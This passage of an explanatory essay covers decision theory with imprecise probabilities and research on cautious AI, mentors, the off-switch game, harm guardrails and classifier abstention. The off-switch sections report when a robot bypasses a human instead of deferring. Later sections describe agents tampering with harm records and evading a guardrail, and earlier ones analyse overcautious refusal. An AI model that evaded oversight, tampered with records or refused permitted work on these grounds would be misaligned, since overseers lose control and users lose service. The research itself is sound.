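The argument for waiting assumes that information helps. Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good showed that, for an agent with a single probability, free information is always worth having before a final decision. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) explains that this result can fail for an agent with a credal set, because learning a piece of evidence can widen the agent's range of probabilities whatever the evidence turns out to be. This effect is called dilation.

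Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. Let E be an unrelated event that the agent knows nothing about, so its probability q could be anything from 0 to 1. An observer who knows both results tells the agent only whether they match. They match if the coin landed heads and E happened, or if it landed tails and E didn't.

Before the observer speaks, the probability of heads is 1/2 under every distribution in the credal set. The probability of a match is also 1/2 under every distribution, because

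½q + ½(1 − q) = ½.

If the observer reports a match, the new probability of heads is the probability of heads and E together, divided by the probability of a match:

½q ÷ ½ = q.

If the observer reports a mismatch, the same calculation gives 1 − q as the probability of heads. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads could be too, whichever report the agent hears.

Now suppose the agent can take a bet that wins 2 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Before the report, the bet is worth 0.5 under every distribution, so a Γ-maximin agent takes it. After a match the bet is worth 3q − 1, and after a mismatch it is worth 2 − 3q. Both range from −1 to 2, so the agent refuses the bet either way. It can foresee that hearing the report will replace a bet worth 0.5 with a refusal worth 0, so it would pay up to 0.5 to avoid hearing it.

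The wider range of probabilities is not absurd in itself, because after the report of a match, a bet on heads has become a bet on E, and the agent is ignorant about E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that the range for one proposition leaves out part of what a credal set represents. Here the full set still records that heads and E go together, so the agent knows that a bet on heads and an equal bet against E would cancel out.

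This justifies the change in belief, but the agent still loses the 0.5. The bet is worth 3q − 1 after one report and 2 − 3q after the other, and these average 0.5 whatever q is. The agent's ignorance of q therefore cancels out across the two reports, but Γ-maximin assesses the worst case separately after each one. Maximality and E-admissibility don't force this loss, since they permit the agent to either take or refuse the bet after each report.

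This objection applies even to a single refusal, because the agent faces only one bet. Developers can also look for systems that would accept a task but would refuse it after consulting another source, whatever the source said. Such a refusal can't be a response to a danger the source revealed, so the system should either have refused in the first place or carried on.

### Plans the agent will not keep

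Before hearing the report, the Γ-maximin agent wants to commit to taking the bet, because that plan is worth 0.5 under every distribution. After hearing the report, it no longer wants to take the bet. This is called dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent's preferences change at a point it can foresee, although its goals stay the same.

Bradley's die example from the previous section shows the harm this can do. Option c pays only on heads, apart from £6 on tails after an even roll. Before the roll, the chance of that £6 leads an agent using Γ-maximin to choose c. After an odd roll, the £6 is no longer possible, and the agent prefers option d because d's worst case is £2 and c's is nothing.

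Suppose an agent can now pay £1 to swap c for d. If it considers only its current choice, it picks c before the roll and pays to swap after an odd roll. It could have had d for free by choosing it at the start.

An agent that looks ahead will choose d from the start, because c leads to this payment. This saves the £1, but averaged over the die roll, the worst case for d is £1, while the worst case for choosing c and sticking to it is £3. The agent would therefore pay up to £2 before the roll for a device that blocks the later exchange. It could get the same protection for free by keeping to its original choice, which philosophers call resolute choice.

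Developers can build that kind of resolve into a program more easily than a person can acquire it. However, a system that keeps to a plan because it made the plan may ignore a good reason to stop. In this example, nothing relevant has changed except that the die has landed, but a real agent has to distinguish that case from one where it has discovered a new danger.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga used two bets to argue that perfectly rational agents never have credal sets with more than one member. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, supposes that an agent will receive two offers in quick succession, both on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

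- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

The agent knows that both offers are coming and learns nothing about H between them. Taking both bets gains $5 whatever happens, and turning both down gains nothing. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one of the bets.

An agent with a single probability p for H always accepts at least one of the bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is negative only if p is above 0.6, and bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is negative only if p is below 0.4, so no value of p makes both negative. But suppose the agent's probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A then ranges from −5 to 12.5, and that of bet B from −7.5 to 10. Maximality and E-admissibility permit the agent to refuse each bet when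 it is offered, so the agent may refuse both.

One of several repairs Elga considers is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 0.45, which leads the agent to accept both bets. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 0.45, it is odd to conclude from it that a ticket paying $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45. The midpoint rule has a worse problem when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and the agent's probability for each ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent values a $100 ticket on each event at $45, so it would pay $135 for a set of three tickets that is certain to pay only $100.

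Another repair is for the agent to narrow its range of probabilities after each choice. When it refuses bet A, it discards the probabilities that favoured accepting, which leaves 0.6 to 0.8, and so it accepts bet B. Elga objects that the agent has changed its mind about the weather without any evidence. Under the same rule, someone who was unsure about rain and put on a poncho should become confident that it will rain.

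The agent could instead keep its beliefs and plan to accept B if it refuses A. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Sally might face B after refusing A, or she might face B alone. Her beliefs and the possible gains and losses from B are the same in both cases, so Elga sees no reason why refusing B should be irrational in one and acceptable in the other. Defenders of resolute choice disagree, since agents that keep their plans end up better off.

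Elga's objection to planning is about what perfect rationality requires, and it is much weaker as advice to a developer. A program that records its refusal of A and then accepts B will never pass up a guaranteed gain in this way. That is reason enough to design it like that, even if Sally has no reason to care about her earlier choice.

Other philosophers reject Elga's premise or his account of the options. Isaac Levi accepted that an agent may refuse both bets. Elga reports that Levi saw no duty to use the same probability in two different decisions, and thought such a duty would make people's judgements too rigid over time. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it. Sarah Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas*, compares the agent to someone in a moral dilemma, who may act on one view and then reasonably change her mind. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective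 probabilities be sharp?*, argue that an agent with a credal set can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

*A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* offers a different answer, under which it can be indeterminate whether a choice is rational. Accepting A is better than refusing it under some probabilities in the set and worse under others, so there is no fact about whether refusing A is a mistake. But refusing both bets is a mistake under every probability in the set, so it is definitely a mistake.

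Γ-maximin does better here than Elga first thought. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepts that an agent that follows the rule and foresees both offers will take both bets. The agent reasons backwards from the second offer. If it has taken A, adding B guarantees $5, while refusing B leaves it with a worst case of −$5, so it will take B. If it has refused A, B alone has a worst case of −$7.50, so it will refuse B and end up with nothing. The agent therefore takes A, because doing so leads to $5 rather than $0. Elga adds that the rule can still require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, as in the coin example.

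This escape works only if the agent knows the second offer is coming. An AI model may receive A and B in separate conversations, with no record of one when it handles the other. If it applies Γ-maximin to each request separately, it will refuse both and forgo the $5. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, because an agent confident of rain should refuse A and one confident of no rain should refuse B.

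### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than when it started. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew, 2023) describes the standard version, in which an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. The agent starts with a choice between A and B and takes B. It pays a little to exchange B for C, and then a little more to exchange C for A. It now has A, which it could have chosen at the start for free.

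A related argument applies to agents with incomplete preferences. When an agent can't rank two options, it often still can't rank them after one is made slightly better or worse. If it were indifferent between them, any such change would make it prefer one of them. This allows the following series of trades, which uses the earlier example where refusing is worth 0 and acting is worth anything from −12 to 7.8.

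1. The system has refused a task, which is worth 0.
2. It gets a chance to act instead. Acting is better under some distributions and worse under others, so maximality permits the change, and the system agrees to act.
3. Before the task begins, it gets a chance to withdraw for a fee of 1. Withdrawing is now worth −1, which is still better than acting under some distributions and worse under others. Maximality permits the change again, and the system withdraws.

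The system is back where it started and has lost 1, and the trades could begin again. Similar losses could occur without anyone trying to exploit the system. For example, an agent that repeatedly starts a job, stops because of doubts and starts again could waste time and money.

This argument is weaker than the one against circular preferences. An agent with circular preferences wants to make every trade, but an agent with incomplete preferences is only permitted to, so it can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the example, it gave up a refusal worth 0 at step 2, so it would not accept a refusal worth −1 at step 3. It would do the task instead, which might be more dangerous if p is really 0.20.

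Bewley's inertia rule stops the trades earlier, at step 2, if refusing is the status quo. But a system that applies the rule to Elga's bets one at a time turns down both. A system that uses Γ-maximin also refuses at step 2 and so avoids this pump, but the die example shows that it can lose money in other ways if it doesn't look ahead.

### Rules that recommend against themselves

Pettigrew is not satisfied with money pumps, because each one shows only that a rule does badly in a specific series of decisions, and the rule might make up for it in others. Pettigrew proposes using an agent's own rule to evaluate different ways of choosing when the agent doesn't know which decision it will face.

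Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, prove that expected utility theory with a single probability recommends itself, provided the agent's choices don't affect the state of the world. They also show that Γ-maximin sometimes doesn't. Their example uses Ellsberg's urn with different payoffs. The agent has an equal chance of facing either of two problems. The amounts are in pounds.

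| Problem | Option | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Alternative | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Second | Bet on black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | Alternative | 11 | 1 | 11 |

In the first problem, the bet on red has an expected value of £3.33, while the alternative's expected value could be as low as £1. In the second, the bet on black or yellow has an expected value of £6.67, while the alternative's could be as low as £4.33. Γ-maximin therefore recommends the bet with known chances in both problems.

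Before the agent knows which problem it will face, it can compare two policies. Always taking the bet with known chances gives it an even chance of £10 or nothing, whatever the colour of the ball, which is worth £5. Always taking the alternative gives it an even chance of £11 or £1, also whatever the colour, which is worth £6. An agent using Γ-maximin would therefore choose the second policy, but once it learned which problem it faced, it would take the bet with known chances in either case.

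Looking ahead solved the problem with Elga's bets, but it doesn't help here because the agent will face only one of the two decision problems and so will never hold a second bet that offsets the first. It can get the £6 only by binding itself in advance or by keeping to a plan that it would later abandon if it followed its own rule.

Pettigrew and colleagues argue that an inconsistency is already a sign of a faulty rule, even if this example depends on a contrived mix of problems. They also give a more general result for Γ-maximin that covers a wide class of expectations about future decisions. Defenders of Γ-maximin present it as a general theory, which weakens the reply that it was only meant for individual choices. A developer also faces this kind of choice between policies, because they have to select a rule before knowing what users will ask.

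Pettigrew's 2023 draft argued that E-admissibility and maximality also undermine themselves, but the 2025 paper concludes that they don't do so in the same strong sense. An agent can pick one distribution from its credal set and maximise expected value under it in every decision. Both rules permit each of these choices and, under fairly weak assumptions, the whole policy.

The drawback is that the agent has to coordinate its choices. Suppose its credal set contains two distributions, which give an event X probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and that it is equally likely to face either of two problems. In each problem, it can take £10 for certain or a gamble that could pay £20. The gamble pays if X doesn't happen in the first problem, and if X does happen in the second. E-admissibility permits the certain £10 in each problem, because each gamble is worth only £8 under one of the distributions.

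But E-admissibility rules out always taking the £10. If the probability of X is 0.4, the agent would do better to gamble in the first problem and play safe in the second, which is worth £11 on average. If the probability is 0.6, doing the reverse is worth £11. Tossing a coin in each problem doesn't help, because that is also worth only £10. The agent has to settle on one distribution and use it in both problems. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how much this differs from having a single probability that the evidence allows but does not require.

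The case against always playing safe becomes stronger if the gambles pay slightly more. If each pays £21, gambling in both problems is worth £10.50 whether or not X happens, because one gamble wins if X happens and the other wins if it doesn't. Always taking the £10 is then worse under every distribution, so even Γ-maximin rules it out as a policy. But when each problem is considered separately, the gamble could be worth as little as £8.40, so taking the £10 is still the Γ-maximin choice.

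### One refusal or a policy of refusing

Only two of these objections can count against a single refusal. One is that the system waited when it could learn nothing useful, and the other is that it would have refused whatever it had learned. The die, Elga's bets, the money pumps and the choice between policies can show that a combination of choices or a general rule is flawed, but not that any particular refusal was a mistake.

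The policy objections are more serious when the risks offset one another, as they do in Elga's bets and in the gambles on X, where whatever makes one choice go badly makes another go well. Many of the risks that AI systems face do not offset one another. Suppose a system receives 100 requests like the one in the main example, all with the same unknown probability of harm between 0.02 and 0.20, and learns nothing about that probability along the way. Acting on all of them is worth anything from −1,200 to 780, so considering the requests together raises the stakes without reducing the uncertainty. Refusing them all is worth 0, and no other policy is better under every distribution.

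Consistency also does not make a system safe. A system that treated the probability of harm as exactly 0.02 would avoid every inconsistency described here. It would never pay to avoid free information or lose money in a pump, and it would recommend its own rule. But it would act on all 100 requests, and if the true probability were 0.20, about 20 would end in harm.

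## When can caution and asking for help be proved safe?

An agent that can learn only by trying things cannot reliably avoid permanent mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) explain in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that any action the agent has not tried could lead to paradise or disaster, and the agent cannot predict which. Doing nothing does not solve this, because inaction may also be fatal.

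Several researchers have studied agents with a mentor, a person or trusted policy that acts when the agent asks. Under certain assumptions, they prove that such an agent is very unlikely to cause a disaster, even though it asks for help less and less often.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent that tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The agent starts by assigning a probability to each of a large set of world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how observations and rewards follow from actions. As it observes the world, it raises the probability of the models that predicted well. It also keeps a set of models of its mentor.

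At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a fraction β.
2. It finds the lowest value that each possible policy has under any of these models, and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do if both were true.
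4. If that estimate exceeds the worst-case value from step 2 by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the next action. It also does so if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

The first two steps apply Γ-maximin to a credal set that changes with the evidence. A model's probability determines whether it enters the set but doesn't matter after that. Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03. A familiar action is worth 0.5 under all of them, and a new action is worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 respectively. With β at 0.8, the set contains only the first two models, so the new action's worst case is 0.8 and the agent prefers it. With β at 0.95, the third model enters the set, the worst case falls to 0.1, and the agent prefers the familiar action. An agent that averaged over all four models would value the new action at about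 0.75 and take it.

A pessimistic agent on its own might never try the new action, however good it was, but the mentor might try it. The agent asks for help when its sampled estimate of the value the mentor would achieve exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, so it asks more often when the mentor might gain more. For example, if the estimate is 0.8 and the worst-case value is 0.5, the gap is 0.3. If the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 0.15.

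Cohen and Hutter prove three main results. The value of the agent's policy eventually comes at least arbitrarily close to the mentor's, and may exceed it. The probability of asking tends to zero. The third result concerns events that have never happened before, provided that a program could detect them within certain limits of time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes such an event for the first time is at least

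1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

Here w is the initial probability of the true world-model. The constant c compares w with the initial probability of a variant that matches the true model until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

The proof relies on the two models making the same predictions until the event, so earlier evidence cannot separate them. The true model's probability is unlikely to fall far below its starting point, so the variant's probability is also unlikely to fall far below its own. If β is close enough to 1, the variant stays in the set, and any policy that would cause the event immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another policy or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, calls the mentor.

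This result is attractive because nobody has to define the disaster in advance. However, the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first for a while, so that the true model gains weight. If this raised w to 0.9, a β of about 0.99999 would be enough.

The theorem also applies to good events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing an unprecedented poisoning may also never produce an unprecedented cure unless the mentor does so first. Still, the agent does more than copy the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

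The safety guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, but the other two results hold only in the limit. They don't bound how long the agent takes to become useful or how often it asks for help before then.

### Why small risks have to be multiplied

Researchers in learning theory usually judge an agent by its average loss, which can be low even when the risk of catastrophe is high. An agent with a 99.9% chance of staying safe at each step looks good on average, but its chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps is about 37% (0.999^1000). For 10,000 steps, it is about 0.005%.

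Plaut and colleagues therefore define each step's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet, and multiply the payoffs. Regret is the gap between the mentor's product and the agent's. It should approach zero as the number of steps grows, and so should the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. The usual standard is weaker because it allows total losses to grow as long as the average loss shrinks. A total loss of 1,000 over a million steps averages 0.001 per step, which may be fine for recommending films but not if each unit of loss is a fatal crash.

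The agent in this model never sees its payoffs, much as a real driver can see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply them to new cases.

For this, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor chose in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a in case x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action in that case. The assumption is that, for some constant L,

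|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Even with this assumption, an agent can ask for help too rarely. If the fraction of steps on which it asks shrinks to zero, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even though the mentor would never cause one.

The proof constructs an environment in which every case is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe. Knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections, so the agent has to guess in any section where it has never asked for help. The other action carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges.

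Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks about 1,000 of a million cases. It then asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about half of those, taking roughly 450,000 wrong actions. The risk averages 1 in 40,000 per wrong action, so the chance of surviving them all is about 0.001%.

With a million sections, the agent would know even less, but each mistake would be so mild that the agent would have about a 78% chance of surviving even if it were always wrong. The proof therefore uses more sections than questions but fewer sections than cases.

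This trap requires a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated, with a separate fact to learn in each section. The agent can escape it if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, operating on every tumour above a certain size is a simple policy, because one number defines it. VC dimension and Littlestone dimension are formal measures of how freely a class of policies can fit arbitrary patterns of actions. If the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is not, the proof also requires that the cases are not too concentrated in a few places.

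Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that meets both goals. It gives more weight to candidate policies that have predicted the mentor's answers well, and uses the weights to propose an action. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor and uses the answer to update the weights. It also asks whenever the current case is far from every earlier case in which it asked and the mentor took the proposed action. Learning the policy limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar cases limits the danger of each one. The algorithm needs both assumptions, since a simple mentor policy is not enough without local generalisation.

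### Doing well when mistakes are permanent

People want an agent to do more than avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward in a world they can change permanently.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the problem with their "Heaven or Hell" example, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Some earlier theories compared an agent with the best it could do from wherever it had ended up. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same place and compare the rewards each collects along its own path. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's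 by almost the maximum possible amount.

They prove that an algorithm of the same kind gets an average reward that approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero. The main step in the proof is to show that the total shortfall in reward over T steps is at most T + 1 times a bound on the extra risk of catastrophe. Since that risk shrinks to zero, so does the average shortfall. Earlier guarantees of this type covered only settings with a finite number of situations, where an agent could eventually ask about every one.

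But the agent may take extremely long to become independent. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps with a question falls in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2)).

Ignoring constant factors, getting this down to 10% takes 10,000 steps if n is 1 and 10²² steps if n is 10. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, although a good summary of it might not. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could help a lot, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking for help.

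### The off-switch game

Those algorithms have built-in rules for when to ask, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a robot would choose to let a person overrule it. The robot can act without giving the human a chance to stop it, which is worth U to the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what is best for the human, but doesn't know U.

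In the running example, with a gain of 10, a loss of 100 and a 0.1 chance of harm, acting is worth −1. If the human knows whether the task is harmful and decides rationally, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the human allows the task only if it is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is again the value of free information, where the information is the human's decision.

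Human mistakes can give the robot a reason not to wait. In a simple version, the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not the task is harmful. Waiting is then worth 9 − 19e, so the robot prefers it to switching off as long as e is below about 47%. If the robot is more confident that the task is harmless, and puts the chance of harm at 0.01, acting is worth 8.9 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.9e. It then acts without asking if the human errs more than about 9% of the time. A robot certain that the task is harmless acts without asking if the human ever makes mistakes.

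Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human responds to the action's true value. A correction happens when the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the human responds to the action's true value. It has less reason to wait when it already strongly favors acting or not acting and the human often overrules it.

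Sometimes the robot should not wait. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. In their simulations, making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warranted made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more when it had more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later relaxed the assumptions about belief and error, showing that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice for any belief about U and any pattern of human irrationality.

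In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add an explicit account of how the robot learns what the human wants. The human first chooses between pairs of options and sends these choices to the robot. The robot uses them to estimate the human's utilities, then acts, does nothing or defers to the human. A boundedly rational human has trouble telling apart options of similar value and sometimes picks the worse one. The results fall into four cases.

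| Human | Robot has no uncertainty | Robot models its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Boundedly rational | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the expected benefit is large enough |

A robot will remain under the supervision of a boundedly rational human only if it models its own uncertainty. Even then, it will bypass a human whose judgement is poor enough. The same researchers first proved this result in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).

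Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred. Robots that kept a distribution over the utilities made decisions much closer to the ideal, even when they only approximated that distribution. This matters because ordinary neural networks often produce single estimates. However, these robots deferred only when they expected that to give the best outcome. A developer could simply program a robot to defer, but it would then make some decisions that it expects to be worse.

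The case for deferring is weaker if consulting the human uses any time or other resources, because a robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a fully rational human. Forced choices can weaken it too. Someone who must pick between two options they cannot compare may choose differently on another day, and Benavoli and colleagues show that the robot then treats the inconsistency as human error. They recommend letting people say that neither option is better.

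### When the robot has reason not to defer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an uncertain AI system might still not defer, either because it does not value learning or because it doubts that it would learn what people actually prefer. The first reason can apply to a cautious system, since an agent that uses Γ-maximin will sometimes give up utility to avoid information.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has a program that will delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the program is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program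 is worth 0.

| Computer | Running legacy program | Running modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the program is worth −1 on average, and a human with version 2.0 should agree, because running it is worth 2 on average. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 overall. The assistant does better if it runs a legacy program without asking and waits only when the program is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

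Bypassing the human benefits the human here, so failing to defer is not always a safety failure. The human would do better still if the assistant reported which type of program it has, because the human could then make every decision and get an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that either party can safely be given the whole decision if the other can communicate everything it has observed. But giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange only a limited message, can lead the assistant to defer less often.

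### Rejecting actions that might be harmful

A developer could also use a cautious system to filter another system's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm and rejects the action if the bound is above a threshold.

The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works, ranked by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory assigns to the action.

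Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and predict a 1%, 3% and 60% chance of harm from an action, respectively. The weighted average is about 2.7%, so a guardrail that used this average with a 5% threshold would allow the action. With α at 0.1, the cautious guardrail drops the third theory, gets a bound of 3%, and also allows the action. With α at 0.01, it keeps the third theory and rejects the action.

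Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never too low. For example, if the true theory starts with a probability of 0.01, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.0005. This result holds even if the source of the data changes over time. Their simpler bound, for data that come independently from one fixed source, is only certain to hold after some unknown amount of data.

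One experiment tested the guardrails on a simulated agent with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. The agent earned a reward each turn, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average probability of harm, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the cautious bound is more useful than the average, though the bound comes with a guarantee.

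The test also showed how risks build up. One guardrail used the true probability of harm for every action, but with a threshold of 10% it still allowed many explosions. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has about a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A threshold for a single action therefore needs to account for how many actions the system will take.

### Is the truth among the models?

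The pessimistic agent and the guardrail both need the true model to be among those they consider. If it isn't, even the worst case they consider may be better than reality. Cohen and Hutter address this by allowing a very large set, such as all the models that a computer could in principle approximate. But a larger set usually gives the true model a lower initial probability. If that probability falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, α in the guardrail example has to fall from 0.0005 to 0.00000005. The guardrail then keeps more far-fetched theories and is likely to reject more harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit this excessive caution as an open problem.

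Data may also fail to distinguish the true theory from a dangerous alternative. For example, a theory that predicts when harm happens and one that predicts when someone records it fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. An agent could then learn to tamper with the records instead of avoiding the harm. Bengio and colleagues show that a sufficiently cautious guardrail would keep both theories until the records are first wrong. It could then block the first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

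The algorithms based on local generalisation do not need a list of world-models, but they must measure similarity correctly. Plaut and colleagues compare a 3 mm spot on an X-ray with a 3.1 mm spot, which usually carries a similar risk. If the risk rises sharply just above 3 mm, a system that compares only size will treat the 3.1 mm spot as familiar and fail to ask for help. The guarantee requires the system to recognise unfamiliar cases perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem.

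### Is there a good mentor?

The guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent can meet them and still be unsafe if its mentor is unsafe. If the mentor has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, an agent that matches it perfectly has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues (2024) argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to build the application.

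The mentor must also be available. In these models, the mentor answers every question before the agent has to act, and the situation does not get worse in the meantime. Garber and colleagues note that the main results of the original off-switch game depend on free human feedback. A real supervisor may be asleep or busy with another case, and may judge unfamiliar cases much worse than ordinary ones.

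### Can anyone compute it?

None of these methods is ready to run on a powerful AI system. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is practical only with very simple sets of models. The algorithm for irreversible environments must build a set of policies that approximates every policy the mentor might have, which can take an enormous amount of computation.

Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the probabilities that their guardrail needs. But these networks would make errors, and the proofs do not cover them. The agent that proposes actions might even learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

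### Asking for help is not the same as doing nothing

Most of these proofs are about agents that defer to a competent mentor. In terms of the test for total harm, they assume that deferring does little harm, then show how an agent can do it sparingly. They do not show that an agent would be safe if it did nothing in the same cases. When every policy has a worst-case value of zero, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent hands control to the mentor rather than stopping. Without a mentor, it would have no reason to prefer inaction, because inaction would also have a worst-case value of zero.

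The guardrail has no mentor to ask when it rejects every action. In Bengio and colleagues' experiment, the episode then ended, so the agent lost any further reward but caused no explosion. A real machine may still be moving, or may have a patient who needs treatment, so its guardrail would also have to estimate the harm from stopping.

The off-switch game includes switching off as an option and sets its value to 0 only as a reference point. The choice depends on U, the value of acting minus the value of switching off. If acting is worth −1 and switching off halfway through a task is worth −15, then U is 14, and a robot that could not reach a human should carry on.

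## How do classifiers decide when to abstain?

Deciding when to abstain is simpler for a classifier than for an agent with a mentor. A classifier labels one input at a time, its answers usually don't affect later inputs, and developers can compare its answers with known labels. Abstention rules for classifiers are therefore older than designs for cautious agents, and many need little extra computation.

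### Chow's rule

The basic rule dates from 1957. Its inventor, C. K. Chow, later described how it trades errors against rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs d. If the most probable class has probability q, answering has an expected cost of 1 − q. Abstaining is cheaper when

q < 1 − d.

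When d is 0.1, the classifier abstains if its top class has a probability below 0.9. It refuses a scan with an 85% chance of being benign, because the expected loss from answering is 0.15, which is above d. It answers if the chance is 93%, because the expected loss is then 0.07, which is below d. With only two classes, the top one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the classifier never abstains once d reaches 0.5.

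Chow's rule applies the test for total harm to one case at a time. The error rate r becomes 1 − q, and d is the harm of the fallback divided by the harm of an error. A developer who sets d at 0.1 assumes the fallback does a tenth as much harm as an error. If it does three tenths as much, the classifier should answer whenever q is above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.9 makes it refuse too often.

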